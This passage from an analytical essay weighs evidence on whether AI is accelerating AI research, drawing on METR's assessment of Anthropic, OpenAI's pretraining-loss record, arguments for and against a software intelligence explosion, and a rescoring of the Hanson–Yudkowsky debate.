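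People's own estimates are similar but unreliable. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

### METR's assessment

A better measure of the loop is how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data than outsiders normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment,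 though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared its growth before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
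| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

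Including unreleased models changes the result considerably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the trend was otherwise unchanged. That reading is hard to defend once internal models are included. Outsiders who see only public models may therefore detect an acceleration late.

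Anthropic's redactions limit what anyone else can check, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for the 90 per cent example, but Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

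METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks and that AI is part of the reason, but it can't show that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout, so a loop with E below 1 could have produced the same result. After one year, a single step up to a faster steady pace would also look much like the start of a continuing acceleration. Telling them apart requires at least one more period of measurement, to see whether the pace has doubled and stayed there or has risen again.

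Even a single step in a self-improvement loop can matter for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

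OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, the average of −log p that pretraining reduces. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the need for shared safety standards outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where the company stood. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

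overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts them into the typical probability a model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
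| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

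Steady growth in model size would not produce this pattern. Under Kaplan's scaling law, each tenfold increase in size removes the same percentage of the loss, so each drop should be smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, such as the training methods, the data or the rate at which OpenAI added computing power. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped improving.

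The record doesn't show how much of the change came from AI doing research, and it leaves out everything after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Loss falling seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times faster.

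The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts his explanation. OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. The steeper line covers less than a year. It also uses release dates, so it would look steeper if OpenAI had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But OpenAI's and METR's evidence comes from different companies and different measures, and both point to faster progress in 2026.

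### Could software alone sustain an explosion?

Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could keep accelerating without new chips. They reason that once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Each efficiency improvement would then let the same chips run more researchers, or better ones.

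Whether a self-improvement loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each doubling of research effort has historically led to two doublings of software efficiency. Once AI does the research, one doubling of efficiency doubles the effort, which leads to two more doublings, and so on, faster each time. If a doubling of effort leads to only half a doubling of efficiency, the process dies away. Eth and Davidson estimate that software has probably been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put the returns above the threshold of one doubling of efficiency per doubling of effort. In image recognition, for instance, the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

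They take two obstacles seriously. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. They answer that more efficient software shortens both experiments and training runs. The last 10 days of the 100-day project would also shrink.

They measure research effort by the number of human researchers, which is a weakness because those researchers were also getting much more computing power for experiments. Some of the improvement credited to extra people may have come from extra chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would stop growing, so the returns could be much lower than the historical record suggests. Efficiency gains would offset this only if small experiments remained a good guide to large models.

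Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared was 9 per cent. Compounded over ten points, research would become four times as productive at 15 per cent per point, but only 2.4 times at 9 per cent. They concluded in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

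The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks ideas are getting harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources, and may also need better AI, to keep up the same pace. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, for example, AI that doubles researchers' productivity leaves the pace unchanged. Impressive gains in coding could therefore occur alongside steady overall progress.

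Naam cited the lack of signs of runaway acceleration as support, but he published in September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record, which both weaken that point. Fitting a curve to past results has other problems, because public results leave out unreleased models, the fit assumes that the loop's strength will stay the same, and the curve's shape depends on how a benchmark index spaces its points. Naam's estimate also differs widely from that of Cunningham and colleagues, who put the actual effect at about three fifths of what is needed. Neither figure is firm because there is so little public data on how companies use AI in research, and Naam asks for better data and says he could be wrong.

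### Friction and open-ended work

Lambert accepts that AI speeds up AI research but expects "lossy self-improvement". He doubts all three conditions that a runaway loop needs: models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that grow from one generation to the next, and no friction that wears the gains away. He thinks that as companies add agents, more of the work is lost or repeated, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, Allen pointed to a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900.

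The patent figures are weak support, since antibiotics, computers and the internet all came after the peak. Lambert's argument about how companies build models is stronger, because a gain on one measure often fails to make the whole model more useful. He wrote in March 2026, and METR's later estimate suggests that progress sped up despite the friction. That estimate does not refute him, though, because progress can speed up once and still follow a straight line afterwards.

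Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A company's agents are usually many copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces noise instead of a better signal. The comparison works well for models that train only on their own unchecked text, but less well for a laboratory, where experiments produce results that no copy of the model could have predicted, and where extra copies can run more tests even though they don't add variety.

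Salvaggio also objects that METR's evidence comes largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan share this concern about the gap between checkable and open-ended work. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect rapid progress, but do not assume that it will end in superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI changes the world. A hospital, for instance, has to retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better model changes how it treats patients.

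Some measurements support the distinction. In an earlier study of whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on its other measures did speed up, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like WeirdML's. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

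However, much of AI research is easy to check. Pretraining loss and the length of a training run, for example, are each a single number. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A loop could accelerate for some time on narrow capabilities while progress elsewhere stayed slow. How far it could go depends on how much of AI research is hard to check, including choosing questions and deciding to abandon a failing approach.

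### Scoring the 2008 debate again

In 2023, a fair-minded judge of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could have put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had expected deep insights to matter far more than computing power, and had thought little of simply enlarging neural networks, which produced much of the progress. The systems of 2023 also relied heavily on imitating people and seldom produced new knowledge, apart from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, and this supported Hanson's emphasis on content. But Hanson had also admired Cyc, though by 2011 he allowed that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. His prediction that broad systems would need many specialised tools had also done badly.

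The judgement about new knowledge is now the most outdated, because the proofs of October and November 2026 went beyond anything in the models' human sources. Those models still began with pretraining on human work, so Hanson's emphasis on content holds up on that point.

The conclusion about computing power also needs some revision. Companies still need enormous amounts of it, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. That makes better methods a more likely cause, as Yudkowsky would have expected. His timescale has been less accurate so far. He described a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, but METR measured a pace that roughly doubled over a year. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have shown signs of acceleration, which fits Hanson's doubt that one project would leave everyone else behind.

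Neither man's main prediction has been tested yet. They disagreed about what would happen once machines could improve themselves without help, but people still choose the research priorities at the companies running self-improvement loops.
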